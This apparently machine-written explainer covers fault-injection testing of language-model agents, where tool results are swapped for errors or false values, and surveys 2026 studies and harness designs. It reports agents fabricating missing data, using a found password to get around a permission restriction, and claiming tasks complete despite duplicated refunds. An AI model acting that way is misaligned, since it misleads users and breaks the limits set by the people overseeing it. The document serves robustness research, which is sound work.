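# Replacing or corrupting the tool results that language-model agents receive

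## What it means to replace a tool result, and how real tools fail

Replacing tool results tests how an AI agent copes with faulty information. An agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, calling tools and reading what they return. The evaluator intercepts a tool's result, replaces it with an error, a damaged record or a false value, and compares the agent's behaviour with a clean run, which is the same task without the fault. This is a form of fault injection, which means deliberately causing failures. Engineers practised it on computer chips long before language models existed.

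### The agent loop

A program around the model, often called the harness, gives it a task and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and some parameters. The model then writes either an answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its parameters. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the harness reads the call and runs the tool, which may query a database, search the web or contact another company's server. The harness then adds the outcome, called the tool result, to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it writes its next step. The cycle repeats until the model writes an answer instead of a call.

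After a tool returns and before its result reaches the model's context, code called the injection layer either passes on the real result or substitutes a replacement. The model has no other way to see the database behind the tool, so it can detect a replacement only from its content, and it cannot tell a well-made one from a real result.

### One order, seven replies

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent what order 4417 came to. The order contains two shirts at $40.00 each and $4.50 for shipping, so the true total is $84.50. The agent calls an order-lookup tool, which replies in JSON, a common text format for structured data. An evaluator could let any of these replies through:

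| What the agent receives | Kind | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The full record, total 84.50 | No fault | Report $84.50 |
| "Error 503: service unavailable" | Loud | Call again; if the error stays, try another source or tell the customer that the total is unavailable |
| "Request timed out" | Loud | The same, though before repeating a call that changes something, such as a refund, check whether the first attempt went through |
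| Broken JSON that stops at "total": 84. | Between the two | Treat the record as damaged and not report $84 |
| An empty list | Silent | Check the order number, or search another way, before telling the customer that the order does not exist |
| A truncated record with the items but no total | Silent | Notice the gap, then fetch the record again or look for the total elsewhere |
| The full record, total 48.50 | Silent | Compare the total with the items and shipping, and report the conflict |

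A loud failure is a tool result containing a notice that something went wrong. A silent failure looks normal but is wrong, incomplete or outdated. Broken JSON fits neither description well, because it contains no notice but is obviously damaged, and many harnesses would turn it into an error message before the model read it. Truncation can be obvious or hard to notice, depending on whether the cut lands in the middle of a word or between two fields.

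The two kinds of failure test different abilities. When the agent receives an error message, it has been told about the problem, and the test shows whether it tries again, finds another approach or admits that it can't complete the task. When the agent receives a wrong total in a correctly formatted record, it must first notice the error itself. If the record had contained only the total, without the items to add up, nothing in it would have given the agent a reason to doubt that total.

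Faults can also be transient or persistent. A transient fault can disappear when the agent repeats the call. One retry fixes a 503 error caused by a brief overload, but retrying only uses up steps if the shop switched the server off last month. Repeating the call can also expose a silent failure. If a wrong total came from an outdated copy of the data, the second call may return $84.50, and the agent can see that the two replies disagree. But if the tool returns $48.50 every time, an agent that double-checks by calling it again becomes more confident in a false figure. The evaluator chooses which kind of fault to simulate by corrupting one call or all of them.

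### Where the method comes from

Fault injection grew up in dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with machines that must keep working when parts of them fail. Failures in large systems are hard to recreate after the event, so engineers cause them. In 1997 Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, described the methods then in use. Some engineers exposed a processor to heavy-ion radiation. Others fitted a socket between a chip and its circuit board and forced false signals onto the pins, or used software to overwrite memory while a program ran. They wanted to know whether the machine detected the fault, contained it and recovered. The socket is a close ancestor of the injection layer, since it leaves the parts on both sides intact and falsifies only what passes between them. (In that older literature a "silent" failure often means a component that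 delivers nothing at all, which is nearly the reverse of the usage here.)

Netflix applied the practice to live services. Its Chaos Monkey program shut down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, when engineers were available to respond. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes the underlying method. Engineers choose a measurable sign of normal operation, cause a realistic failure for one group of users but not another, and check whether the measure differs between the groups. In the paper's example, they make every request to the bookmark service fail for a small group of customers, then check that these customers still start videos at the usual rate. The unaffected customers serve as the control, as clean runs do in agent testing. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a platform Netflix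 later built to generate and run such experiments automatically.

### When the system under test can read

In the systems that Netflix tested, the faulty input went to ordinary programs, whose responses programmers had decided in advance. If the order service times out, a conventional web shop runs whatever code someone wrote for a timeout, or crashes if nobody wrote any. Even this kind of error handling is hard to get right. Basiri and colleagues cite a study that attributed 92% of catastrophic system failures to incorrect handling of non-fatal errors.

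An agent reads the error message as text rather than following a fixed branch of this sort. Its next step depends on the wording, the rest of the context and partly on chance, so two runs of the same task can go differently. Unlike conventional error-handling code, it can work out from a message which parameter was wrong and correct it, or recognise $8,450 as an odd price for two shirts. But it can also invent a missing total and state it as confidently as it would the true one, which a conventional program would do only if somebody had written it that way.

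*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear and automotive practice to define fault robustness as accuracy under injected tool faults divided by accuracy in clean runs, capped at 1. An agent that solves 80% of tasks in clean runs and 60% under faults scores 0.75. The ratio is easy to compare across agents, but it treats an agent that admits it could not retrieve a customer's total the same as one that misleads the customer by making up a total, because both have failed the task.

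### How production APIs fail

Evaluators should choose which faults to inject based on how tools fail in practice, but the evidence on that is recent and patchy. Many tools are thin wrappers around an API, the interface through which one company's software answers requests from another's. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined such interfaces in *SilentProbe*, beginning with four calls to one commercial people-search service. A query for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 people when it used the vendor's own code for the job title, "vp". The same query returned zero when it used "vice_president" instead. When it used "vp" but wrote the size range with a hyphen instead of the vendor's comma, it returned 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no size range. The server had ignored the size condition but still returned the status code for success, as it did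 for the other three calls.

Li and colleagues call the discarded condition a silent drop and rate it more dangerous than the empty reply. A careful reader may find zero results strange, but a long list of real people gives no hint of a problem, even though most of them work at companies of the wrong size.

They trace both failures to the way vendors publish their rules. An API's schema, its machine-readable description, can list a parameter's permitted values so that software can reject all others. But often the rule appears only in prose for human readers, or nowhere. Across 2,501 public API documents with 721,320 parameters, 15.2% of parameters had a machine-checkable constraint, and 40.1% of the documents stated at least one constraint in prose that the schema left out.

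The researchers then tested live services. For each parameter, they sent a base query without it (twice, to measure how much the results varied between identical queries), a query with a valid value, and queries with that value altered as a language model might plausibly alter it: a synonym, another separator, a plural. They compared the number of results and the first few rows to determine what the server did. If the altered value gave the same result as the valid one, the server had interpreted it correctly. If the result matched the base query, the server had discarded the value. If the result was empty where the valid value found rows, the server had searched for a term outside its vocabulary. They scored 219 alterations across 71 parameters and 27 vendors. Among the alterations that servers did not interpret correctly, parameters with machine-checkable constraints returned an explicit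 error in 111 of 111 cases, while parameters with prose-only constraints failed silently in 44 of 61.

Every request passed through Monid, an intermediary that offers many vendors' services through a single interface, and Monid's own validator raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached a vendor. The perfect record therefore mostly reflects the validator and is little evidence of what a vendor does with a bad value when an agent calls it directly. Li and colleagues answer that the validator is the mechanism they are describing. That is fair for the 44 silent failures, because those requests passed validation and the vendors mishandled them. Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, and their sample covers only read-only calls costing two cents or less. They also excluded 42 parameters that had no visible effect on the results, which may bias the study the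 other way, since some of those may be cases where a valid value was silently dropped.

Loud failures also varied in how informative their error messages were. The validator's messages named the offending parameter and listed the legal values. All 14 rejections from vendors said only "Invalid input: HTTP 400", so an agent could only guess what was wrong. One vendor sent a bare 400 code, which normally means a faulty request, when callers were sending requests too fast. An agent that interpreted the code in the usual way would rewrite a correct query instead of waiting.

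Twelve models, including Grok 4.6, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B, then worked with some of these services. One service describes its department field with a single example, "executive", and does not list the accepted terms. The models chose an unrecognised term in all 88 attempts, but in none of 89 attempts after the researchers added the accepted terms to the schema. This is strong evidence that the interface causes the failure, at least for these models. When a run ended in an empty result, the agents seldom looked further (11 of 94 tried another value).

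Replacing tool results cannot capture a related failure, in which the agent's call is less specific than it should be and the tool responds to that call as written. When a car-listing service documented its condition field as "used or new", models looking for certified pre-owned cars asked for "used" in 23 of 23 attempts, although the service also accepts a code for certified cars.

### What goes missing from scientific databases

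Omission was the main problem in the other field audit. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) studied tools in ToolUniverse, a collection that gives agents access to scientific databases. It traces each result from the database to its API, then to the wrapper (the small program that presents the API to the agent as a tool) and finally to the agent. Information can disappear at every step. In the paper's standard example of a silent failure, an API returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent then reports on "the records" as if it had them all.

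A language-model agent looked for such cases by comparing documentation, release notes and bug reports for places where website, API and wrapper disagreed, and it wrote test queries for each suspected fault. Two authors checked 198 test cases on 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 failures. The most common were missing data or fields (38) and problems with search, filtering and ranking (20). The API layer was the source of 52 failures and the wrapper of 25. The website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows the estimated probability that a peptide is active against microbes, but the API omits those fields, so an agent using it cannot tell that the estimates exist.

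The test cases came from a search for suspected faults, so 91 out of 198 is not a failure rate, and the authors warn against treating the proportions as typical. The audit is better evidence of how tools fail than of how often. It shows that real tools leave out fields and cut off lists without notice, in layers the agent does not see. The agent in these tests, which ran on a small Gemini model, generally reported obvious failures such as refused authorisation but often did not mention a possible truncation.

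### Faults taken from user logs

For *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) annotated logs of conversations between users and agents and counted the tool faults to identify five kinds that were both common and harmful. Their example is an airline reservation that allows one suitcase. In an execution failure, the tool returns a 503 error. An incomplete response leaves out some of the fields, and an erroneous output lists first class and three suitcases. A misleading signal keeps the correct number but adds a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra baggage free. Redundant information surrounds the correct number with timestamps and log entries.

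A language model rewrites real tool results into these forms. Its instructions came from a search for those that most hurt the performance of a reference agent, OpenAI's o3, while leaving the task solvable. The researchers then tested 24 models on customer-service, delivery and shopping tasks and on multi-step search questions. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average across runs with either tool faults or muddled user instructions, and tool faults lowered it more. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, tool faults lowered GPT-5.2's score from 0.81 to 0.61 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 0.73 to 0.57, both with extended reasoning switched on. For most models, a fault in the middle of a task did more harm than one near the start or the end.

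Execution failures did the most damage on average, but the ranking changes with the task, as the success rates of GPT-5.2 show (in per cent):

| Tasks | Clean | Execution failure | Incomplete | Erroneous | Misleading | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 79.2 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 78.7 | 60.4 | 66.7 |
| Retail | 73.2 | 34.8 | 40.8 | 49.9 | 54.5 | 66.7 |
| Delivery | 62.1 | 28.7 | 56.3 | 48.6 | 59.4 | 60.2 |
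| In-store | 65.0 | 54.0 | 42.0 | 57.0 | 49.0 | 65.0 |

Missing data did the most harm on the in-store tasks, and misleading notes did the most on the airline tasks. Small differences between scores deserve little weight because the paper gives two clean delivery scores for this model, 62.1 where it reports tool faults and 51.0 where it reports user faults. The in-store scores for redundant information also match the clean scores to the decimal for every model.

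These figures do not show that loud failures are more dangerous than believable wrong values. An agent that never receives the data cannot finish the task, and a success rate counts this as a failure even when the agent reports the problem honestly. The damage from a believable wrong value depends on what the agent then tells people or does to them, which a success rate does not record.

### Faults in unmeasured proportions

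Li and colleagues object that robustness research on agents "injects a distribution it has not measured". Their main target is AgentNoiseBench, which doesn't report how often its categories of fault occur in the real world. The instructions used to generate its faults also aim for maximum damage, so neither the proportions nor the severity of its faults is sampled from real use.

The objection is correct for any single headline figure. Whoever publishes an average has chosen each fault's share of the tasks, knowingly or not, and that choice can change the result substantially. Let *p* be the share of faulty tasks that suffer a given fault, and *s* the agent's success rate under that fault. Overall success on faulty tasks is the sum of *p* × *s* over all the faults. With equal shares for the five faults, GPT-5.2 succeeds on about 49% of the retail tasks. If 80% of the tasks had redundant information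 and the rest had incomplete responses, the same agent would succeed on about 62%. If 80% had incomplete responses and the rest had execution failures, it would succeed on about 40%.

The objection does not apply to the separate success rates. They show how an agent behaves once a certain fault has occurred, which is worth knowing however often the fault occurs, and which fault injection has always been best at showing. Hsueh and colleagues wrote that injection suits only emulated faults and cannot yield measures such as the mean time between failures, for which engineers had to observe systems in real use. Netflix's engineers also worried little about frequencies. They recommended past outages as a source of faults, but considered any input that might disrupt the service a good candidate.

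*SilentProbe* does not supply the missing proportions either. Its figure of 44 in 61 is the chance of silent failure once a caller has sent an altered value to a parameter with a rule stated only in prose. It does not measure how often deployed agents send such values. Li and colleagues chose not to estimate how common silent failure is overall, because the answer would depend on which services they sampled. The ToolUniverse audit explicitly makes no claim to be representative.

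Their complaint about missing categories is harder to answer. None of the five faults in AgentNoiseBench is a silent drop, in which the server discards a filter and returns rows that are true and complete but answer a broader question than the agent asked. Li and colleagues add that simulated tools cannot show this failure, because a simulator works from documentation and no documentation mentions the discarded filter. That is true unless an evaluator who knows about silent drops injects one, which is easy to do by running the agent's query with a filter removed and returning the result. Measuring how often silent drops happen would take far more work, because someone would have to check the results that deployed agents received against the truth, and a silent failure leaves no entry in an error log to count.

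## Building the layer that intercepts and replaces results

The core of an injection layer is one function, which the harness calls in place of the tool:

```
number = 0

handle(tool, arguments):
    number = number + 1
    rule = find_rule(tool, arguments, number)    # always none in a clean run
    real = nothing

    if rule is none or rule.runs_tool:
        real = run(tool, arguments)

    if rule is none:
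        result = real
    else:
        result = rule.replace(real)              # a fixed text, or an edited copy
        rule.update()                            # decides what a retry will get

    log(number, tool, arguments, rule, real, result)
    return result
```

Suppose a rule covers the first call to the order-lookup tool whose arguments contain "4417". When the agent first looks up that order, the function runs the real lookup, receives $84.50 and returns $48.50. For every other call, `find_rule` returns nothing and the agent gets the real reply. To simulate a 503 error, the evaluator would write a rule that returns the error text without calling the tool. The log keeps the real reply beside the false one because whoever scores the run needs to know both.

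### Where to put it

The simplest arrangement wraps the intercepting function around tool code on the evaluator's machine. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, did this with tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose file systems, trading accounts and ticket desks are Python objects. Kraishan called those objects directly instead of through the benchmark's harness, so every call passed through the injection layer. This lets an evaluator place a fault at an exact step and inspect the whole state of the simulated world before and after it. But the objects are not production services, and they fail only in ways that somebody programmed.

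Some agent frameworks provide a place to attach such a wrapper. Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing* documents a ready-made plugin for one of them. For each test case, the developer lists which tools should fail and how. Before a call, the plugin can cancel the tool and return a timeout, a network error, an execution error or a validation error. After a call, it can shorten text fields, delete a share of the fields or overwrite a share of the values with garbage. An option adds a no-fault version of every case. The plugin is less suited to subtle faults. It selects tools by name and allows each tool only one effect per case. Its garbage values are also far easier to notice than a believable wrong value, such as a total of $48.50, which still needs custom code.

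A proxy sits further out, between the agent program and separate tool servers. Many of these servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to agents. A proxy that follows MCP can act as a server to the agent and as an agent to the real server, so neither side's code has to change. MCP-Injector, from *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026), and the workbench in *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) both work this way.

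Tools that run on live servers can return different results from one run to the next. A weather service may give a different answer an hour later, and the evaluator then can't tell whether the fault or the weather changed the agent's behaviour. To avoid this, AgentCheck stores each reply from the clean run under the tool's name, the arguments and the number of the call. In the faulted run, it replays the stored replies and changes exactly one. When Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 scenarios with the same stored replies, each one passed or failed as before. However, a fault may well cause the agent to depart from the calls it made in the clean run. AgentCheck then sends the agent's calls to the live server, where the results can vary again.

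The clean run also makes real tool calls, so if the agent issues a refund while AgentCheck is recording, the customer gets the money. Mazumder and Lia therefore intend live comparisons only for read-only or sandboxed servers.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, cause real failures in the agent's environment. Their testbed, RetryRealistic, builds a fresh directory of real files, a local web server and SQLite databases for each run. To test a refused permission, it removes all permissions from a file and lets the operating system produce the error. A real failure is consistent across tools. An agent that cannot open the file with the file reader cannot print it from the command line either, whereas a wrapper that fakes the refusal for one tool leaves the file readable through the other. The agent can also repair the fault by restoring the permissions.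 Kaynar and colleagues normally blocked this, but when they allowed it, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct recovery from refused permissions rose from 9.7% to 81.9%.

This approach gives the experimenter somewhat less control. The operating system determines the wording of the error, and the experimenter can't make it return a believable wrong total. RetryRealistic therefore uses an ordinary injection layer for most of its nine fault types, including timeouts and truncated results. Its realism is also limited, because the command line accepts only 24 commands and the web server returns prepared answers.

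The ToolMaze benchmark in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 270 hand-written imitation tools that look up their answers in fixed tables. Network problems cannot disturb a run, but the benchmark also lacks the oddities of real services, such as the discarded filters that Li and colleagues found.

AgentChaos has a similar purpose, but according to its *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, it alters the replies that the agent program receives from the language model. For instance, it can cut the model's answer to 30% of its length or tamper with the model's tool call. This tests how the surrounding program copes with a faulty model. AgentChaos does not change the tool results, so it cannot show whether the model would notice a wrong one.

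### Whether the real tool should run

When the layer returns a false reply, whether it also runs the real tool makes little difference for a lookup, but for an action it can change what the agent should do next. Suppose the agent issues a refund and then reads "Request timed out". If the layer suppressed the call, the customer has not been refunded and the agent should try again. If the layer ran the call and withheld the reply, a second attempt pays the customer twice. The agent reads the same words either way, so the evaluator has to choose whether the call runs and record that choice.

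Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested what happens when an action takes effect but the reply is lost or arrives late. Xu recorded actions at the target system, separately from the agent program's own log. With simpler configurations of that program, the action happened more than once in 66 of 100 trials; with a full set of safeguards, it was never repeated. Xu replayed stored model responses instead of querying a model, so these figures measure the software around the model, not any agent's judgement. Keeping a separate record is still worthwhile in any test that involves actions, because an agent's own account cannot establish how many times an action, such as a refund, took place.

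Most injection layers skip the tool call when they inject an error but run the tool when they inject a wrong value. The Strands plugin does this, as does MCP-Injector, which returns error messages without contacting the server but creates wrong values by editing the server's actual reply. Kraishan's corruption also changes only the reply and leaves the environment as a successful call would have left it, so if the final state is wrong, the fault did not directly cause it. An evaluator can also suppress an update and report success, so that the reply contradicts the record. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that an agent's later calls may expose such a contradiction in time, too late or never.

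### What a retry gets

The line `rule.update()` determines whether a fault is transient or persistent. The studies set it differently:

| Test | After a transient fault | After a persistent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | The tool works normally | Unclear (see below) |
| ToolMaze | The tool works normally | The tool stays unavailable, or keeps returning corrupted data |
| RetryRealistic | Each retry has a 50% chance of success | Every retry fails or returns damaged data again |
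| MCP-Injector | The fault resets after one call | The fault hits every later call that matches |

RetryRealistic gives each retry a 50% chance of success, which resembles an overloaded service but makes the score depend partly on luck. An agent that sensibly retries three times still has a one-in-eight chance of failing every time. A fault that always clears on the second call removes this randomness, but it also rewards an agent that retries everything without reading the error.

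Kraishan's missing-tool fault is hard to place in the table because the paper states that calls behave normally after a fault has fired, but also describes a lost tool as "the one fault no retry can undo". Anyone who reuses the harness should check the code to see which applies, because calling the tool again wastes a step if the fault is permanent.

An error message should correctly indicate whether a retry can succeed. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues keep separate lists of transient errors, such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable" and "Too Many Requests", and permanent errors, such as "Tool Permanently Removed" and "Account Quota Exhausted". If the evaluator paired "Service Temporarily Unavailable" with a fault that never clears, the test would penalise an agent for believing the message.

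Frameworks can also retry failed calls without involving the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) lists several that have their own handlers for failed calls. For example, LangChain offers a component that retries tools, and a plugin for Google's agent kit retries a failed tool up to three times. If the injection layer sits beneath a handler that retries calls, a transient fault can vanish before the model reads anything, and the run then tests the handler. Mazumder and Lia do this on purpose when they test a retry wrapper as a remedy, but such a run doesn't show that the agent coped with an error.

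### What the agent reads

Where an error appears in the model's context can change what the model does next, even when the wording stays the same. Woo and colleagues showed this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. When they deleted the failed call from the conversation and attached a note about it to the user's earlier message, Llama models often stopped when they should have acted. The problem went away when they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user turn.

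An evaluator should send injected errors through the channel that real errors use. In MCP, that is a tool result with an error flag. Sending the same words in a result marked as successful, or raising an exception that crashes the harness, would test something different. Frameworks also handle errors differently. In experiments by Iannillo and colleagues, the OpenAI Agents SDK passed on a flagged result, and LangChain turned an exception into a tool message. A third agent added the error to running notes, which a language model condensed when they grew too long. The log should include the text that reached the model, since it may differ from what the layer sent.

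MCP-Injector delays a reply by 30 seconds because the connection times out after 60, and a delay past that limit would produce a missing reply instead of a slow one.

To compare models on equal terms, ToolMaze fixes the replacement text in advance for each task and type of fault, so every model reads the same error or the same wrong data. If a program generated the text during the run, one model might get an obvious mistake and another a subtle one. But fixed text cannot adapt to the call. If the prepared text gives a wrong price in euros and the agent asks for pounds, the mismatch reveals the fault. Editing the tool's real reply avoids this problem, as Kraishan does by changing a number by 20 to 60%, but agents that make different calls will then read different errors.

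Random edits and random timing are repeatable if the program draws them from a seed, a number that determines the whole random sequence. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) derives its seeds from the task, the trial, the step and the recovery attempt, among other things. A rerun then has the same faults, while the pattern of faults differs between tasks. The paper also lists the method under test as an input to the seed. Taken literally, this would give two methods different faults on the same task, so an evaluator who wants matched comparisons should leave the method out of the seed.

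Seeding the random number generator does not equalise the number of faults across tasks when each step has its own chance of failing. At 10% per step, a two-step task has a 19% chance of at least one fault, and a ten-step task has a 65% chance. Longer tasks will look more fragile partly because they contain more faults.

### When several tools can do the same step

Injecting a fault into a named tool works well if the agent has to use that tool. But an agent may be able to convert dollars to euros with either of two services, A and B. If the evaluator breaks only A and the agent picks B, the agent never encounters the fault, and the evaluator learns nothing about how it handles failure.

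ToolMaze instead attaches the fault to a group of interchangeable tools. The first tool the agent calls in the group fails, and the layer blocks any further faults in that group. For example, if the agent calls A first and reads "Tool Permanently Removed", A stays broken and its substitute, B, works. The most complex tasks contain several such groups, and each group can fail once.

This rule gives every agent that reaches the step both a fault and a way around it, which a test of recovery needs. The initial choice between A and B doesn't matter, because whichever service the agent chooses first always fails. To test whether agents can pick the more reliable service, an evaluator would have to assign the fault to one service, regardless of which the agent chooses first.

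### Tests to run before the first trial

Kraishan's harness comes with a self-test, to run before collecting any data. On every task, it checks that:

- a clean run contains no fault;
- each fault fires exactly once, at or after its planned step;
- a corrupted value differs from the real one but keeps its type, so that a number remains a number;
- corruption leaves the state of the environment untouched;
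- the same inputs produce the same fault on repeated runs.

Empty results are the one exception because they contain nothing to alter. Kraishan's layer replaces them with placeholder text, as it did in 2 of the 374 corruption trials in the analysis.

A proxy needs a further test, because it might affect the agent even when it injects nothing. Iannillo and colleagues ran every task without their proxy and again with the proxy passing everything through. None of the 18 score comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The proxy added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per call. However, in one of the six model-framework combinations, scores were 0.27 to 0.45 points lower with the proxy on a 10-point scale, and the researchers accept that it may have had a slight effect there.

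The injected fault must also change the result the agent receives. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) includes a fault that redirects a call to the wrong tool, and the paper requires that tool to behave differently from the intended one. If the call went to an identical backup server, the log would record a fault even though the agent received the correct result.

### Faults that never arrive or change nothing

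A harness can pass all these tests and still fail to inject a fault, because a live agent may never call the targeted tool. For the missing-tool and schema-drift faults, Kraishan chose target tools from the benchmark's reference solutions so that the agent would have a reason to call them. Even so, the missing-tool fault fired in only 71% of its trials and schema drift in 74%. Timeouts, which could affect any tool, fired in 99%, and corruption in 97%.

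Kraishan excluded trials in which the planned fault never fired, leaving 1,694 of 1,920. Excluding them is better than counting them as successes, but it changes the sample. The remaining missing-tool trials are those in which the agent chose the expected tool, and agents that do so may also differ from others in how well they recover. Faults tied to a particular tool could fire only when the agent called that tool, at a median of step 5, while timeouts and corruption fired at a median of step 2. Kraishan therefore treats the comparison between timeouts and corruption as the cleanest.

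In RetryRealistic, the planned fault never fired in 118 of 2,100 runs. A less visible problem is that its truncation fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired. In those 84 runs, the targeted call had returned a single row, an error, or a web reply with no numbers to alter, so the agent read the unaltered result. Kaynar and colleagues kept all of these runs in their results, which probably makes truncation look less harmful than it is. An evaluator can find such cases by comparing `real` with `result` in the log.

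MCP-Injector was set to inject faults in 450 runs, but 55 of them received none. In 29 of these the agent made no tool call, and in the other 26 the layer had selected an intermittent fault that never fired. The average task-completion score fell by 60% with these runs included and by 67% without them. Both figures are worth reporting, because the first describes how this schedule of faults affects agents overall, while the second is closer to the effect of a fault that actually occurs. However, the excluded runs are not a random sample, since many come from agents that answered from memory.

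The mix of faults that fire can also differ from the planned mix. MCP-Injector selects a fault at an agent's first tool call, and a permanent fault then affects every later call. Permanent wrong output made up 12.5% of the planned selection but 28.9% of the faults that fired. Agents that received wrong output kept calling tools and encountered an average of 7.5 faults per run, while agents that received permanent errors encountered 4.2. Intermittent faults made up 8% of the planned selection but 0.3% of the faults that fired. An intermittent error had a 2.2% chance of firing on any one call, and the median run contained two calls. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was too small to describe how agents handle intermittent faults.

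These problems are visible only with a record made at the moment of injection. Xu's first trials lacked direct evidence of whether a reply had disappeared or only arrived late, so Xu had to run a second set that included it. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records faulted and normal calls in the same kind of log entry, which makes it easier to compare faulted and clean runs step by step. MCP-Injector labels each false reply so that logging software can tell it from a real failure. The evaluator has to make sure that the harness removes any such label before the reply reaches the model, because the label would reveal the fault the model is supposed to detect.

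## Injecting errors, timeouts and missing tools

A loud fault is easy to write, because the replacement is a short message. Deciding how the agent should respond takes more thought, since the right response differs from one message to the next. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, give sample messages for most of the common loud faults, and Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, lists the right response to several. Applied to the shop's order lookup, they look like this:

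| Fault | Sample replacement text | Right response | Skill tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout on a lookup | "Error: request timed out after 30s" | Repeat the call | Retrying |
| Rate limit | "429 Too Many Requests. Retry after 20 seconds." | Wait 20 seconds, then repeat the call | Waiting |
| Server error | "503 Service Unavailable" | Retry after a pause; if the error stays, try another source or report the outage | Knowing when to stop retrying |
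| Refused permission | "403 Forbidden: this account cannot read orders" | Use a source the account may read, or tell the user which access is missing | Reporting a limit and respecting it |
| Withdrawn tool | "Tool order_lookup has been permanently removed" | Use another tool, or report that none is left | Finding another route |
| Renamed parameter | "400: unknown field 'order_id'; required field 'order_number' missing" | Send the call again with the new name | Reading the message and reformulating the call |

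Small changes in wording change which skill is tested. A bare "400 Bad Request" in the last row, for example, would test guesswork instead. The agent also needs the means to respond correctly. Limbo, the sandbox that Li built, gives it one tool to advance a simulated clock and another to reach a simulated human operator. Without a way to wait, an agent that reads "Retry after 20 seconds" can only retry immediately, and the evaluator would blame the model for a gap in the harness.

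Since a 503 error may be transient or persistent, the evaluator should decide before the first run how many attempts are reasonable.

Permission errors need separate treatment because somebody may have set the restriction on purpose. If the agent finds a database password in a configuration file and uses it to read the order, it completes the task by breaking a rule. RetryRealistic counted an agent that restored a file's permissions as having recovered correctly, which is fair only if the file's owner would have agreed. An agent can also obey the restriction and still fail, by inventing the contents of a file it isn't allowed to open.

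### When a timed-out action may have gone through

Retrying a timed-out refund, unlike a lookup, risks paying the customer twice, because the agent doesn't know which of three things happened:

| What happened to the refund | What an immediate check finds | Right next step |
|---|---|---|
| It never ran | No refund | Issue it again |
| It ran, but the reply disappeared | The refund | Leave it alone |
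| It is still in progress | No refund yet | Repeat it with the same idempotency key, wait, or ask a person |

An idempotency key is a label that the caller attaches to a request. A service that supports these keys carries out a request with a given key at most once and answers any repeat with the original outcome, so the agent can safely resend in all three cases.

Without a key, a check cannot distinguish a refund that never ran from one still in progress. Li proves that no policy based only on checking solves this. Suppose an agent always finishes the job within ten minutes when the refund never ran. It must then reissue the refund within those ten minutes. If the original request is instead still in progress and takes longer than ten minutes, every check gives the same result, so the agent reissues the refund at the same point. The original then goes through as well, and the refund is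 issued twice. The agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest time a request can remain in progress and waits that long before checking.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), one of several studies to measure duplicated actions, tested automatic retries after an action had succeeded but its reply had been lost. A program retried each failed call up to three times without consulting the model. It duplicated an action in 53% of 960 trials, which covered twelve workflows and two small Llama models. The rate depended heavily on the service. In five workflows with no protection against repeats, the action ran more than once in all 400 trials, while a database that rejected the second copy of a change had no duplicates. Attaching a key to every action, so that a service could recognise repeats, lowered the overall rate only to 45%, because just three of the twelve services supported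 keys. The rate for those three fell to zero.

Li tested the models' own decisions in Limbo, whose six simulated services record every completed action. The figures below are the percentage of runs with a duplicated action. The first column covers cases in which an immediate check would reveal the outcome: a lost reply, a server error sent after the action had succeeded, and a half-finished batch.

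| Model | A check reveals the outcome | Request still in progress |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 59 |
| Grok 4.7 | 11 | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21 | 71 |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43 | 70 |

A ninth model, GPT-4.1, did worse in both columns but completed only 87% of its runs. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's 25% is 13% to 42%.

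The first six models in the table almost always checked before retrying, and after a lost reply they duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. But when the original request needed another 90 simulated seconds to complete, they checked, found no sign of it and sent it again. Waiting seldom helped, because agents didn't know how long to wait. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still produced a duplicate. When the six models had no way to check an action, they usually asked the operator, and they duplicated 13% of these actions, compared with 28% to 31% of similar actions they could check.

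In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so an evaluator who reads only the final answer would miss most duplicates. The figures also depend on the prompt. Every task ended with an instruction to perform each action exactly once, and when Li removed it, duplicates in the cases that a check could resolve rose from 12% to 22% across six models, mostly because of the weaker models.

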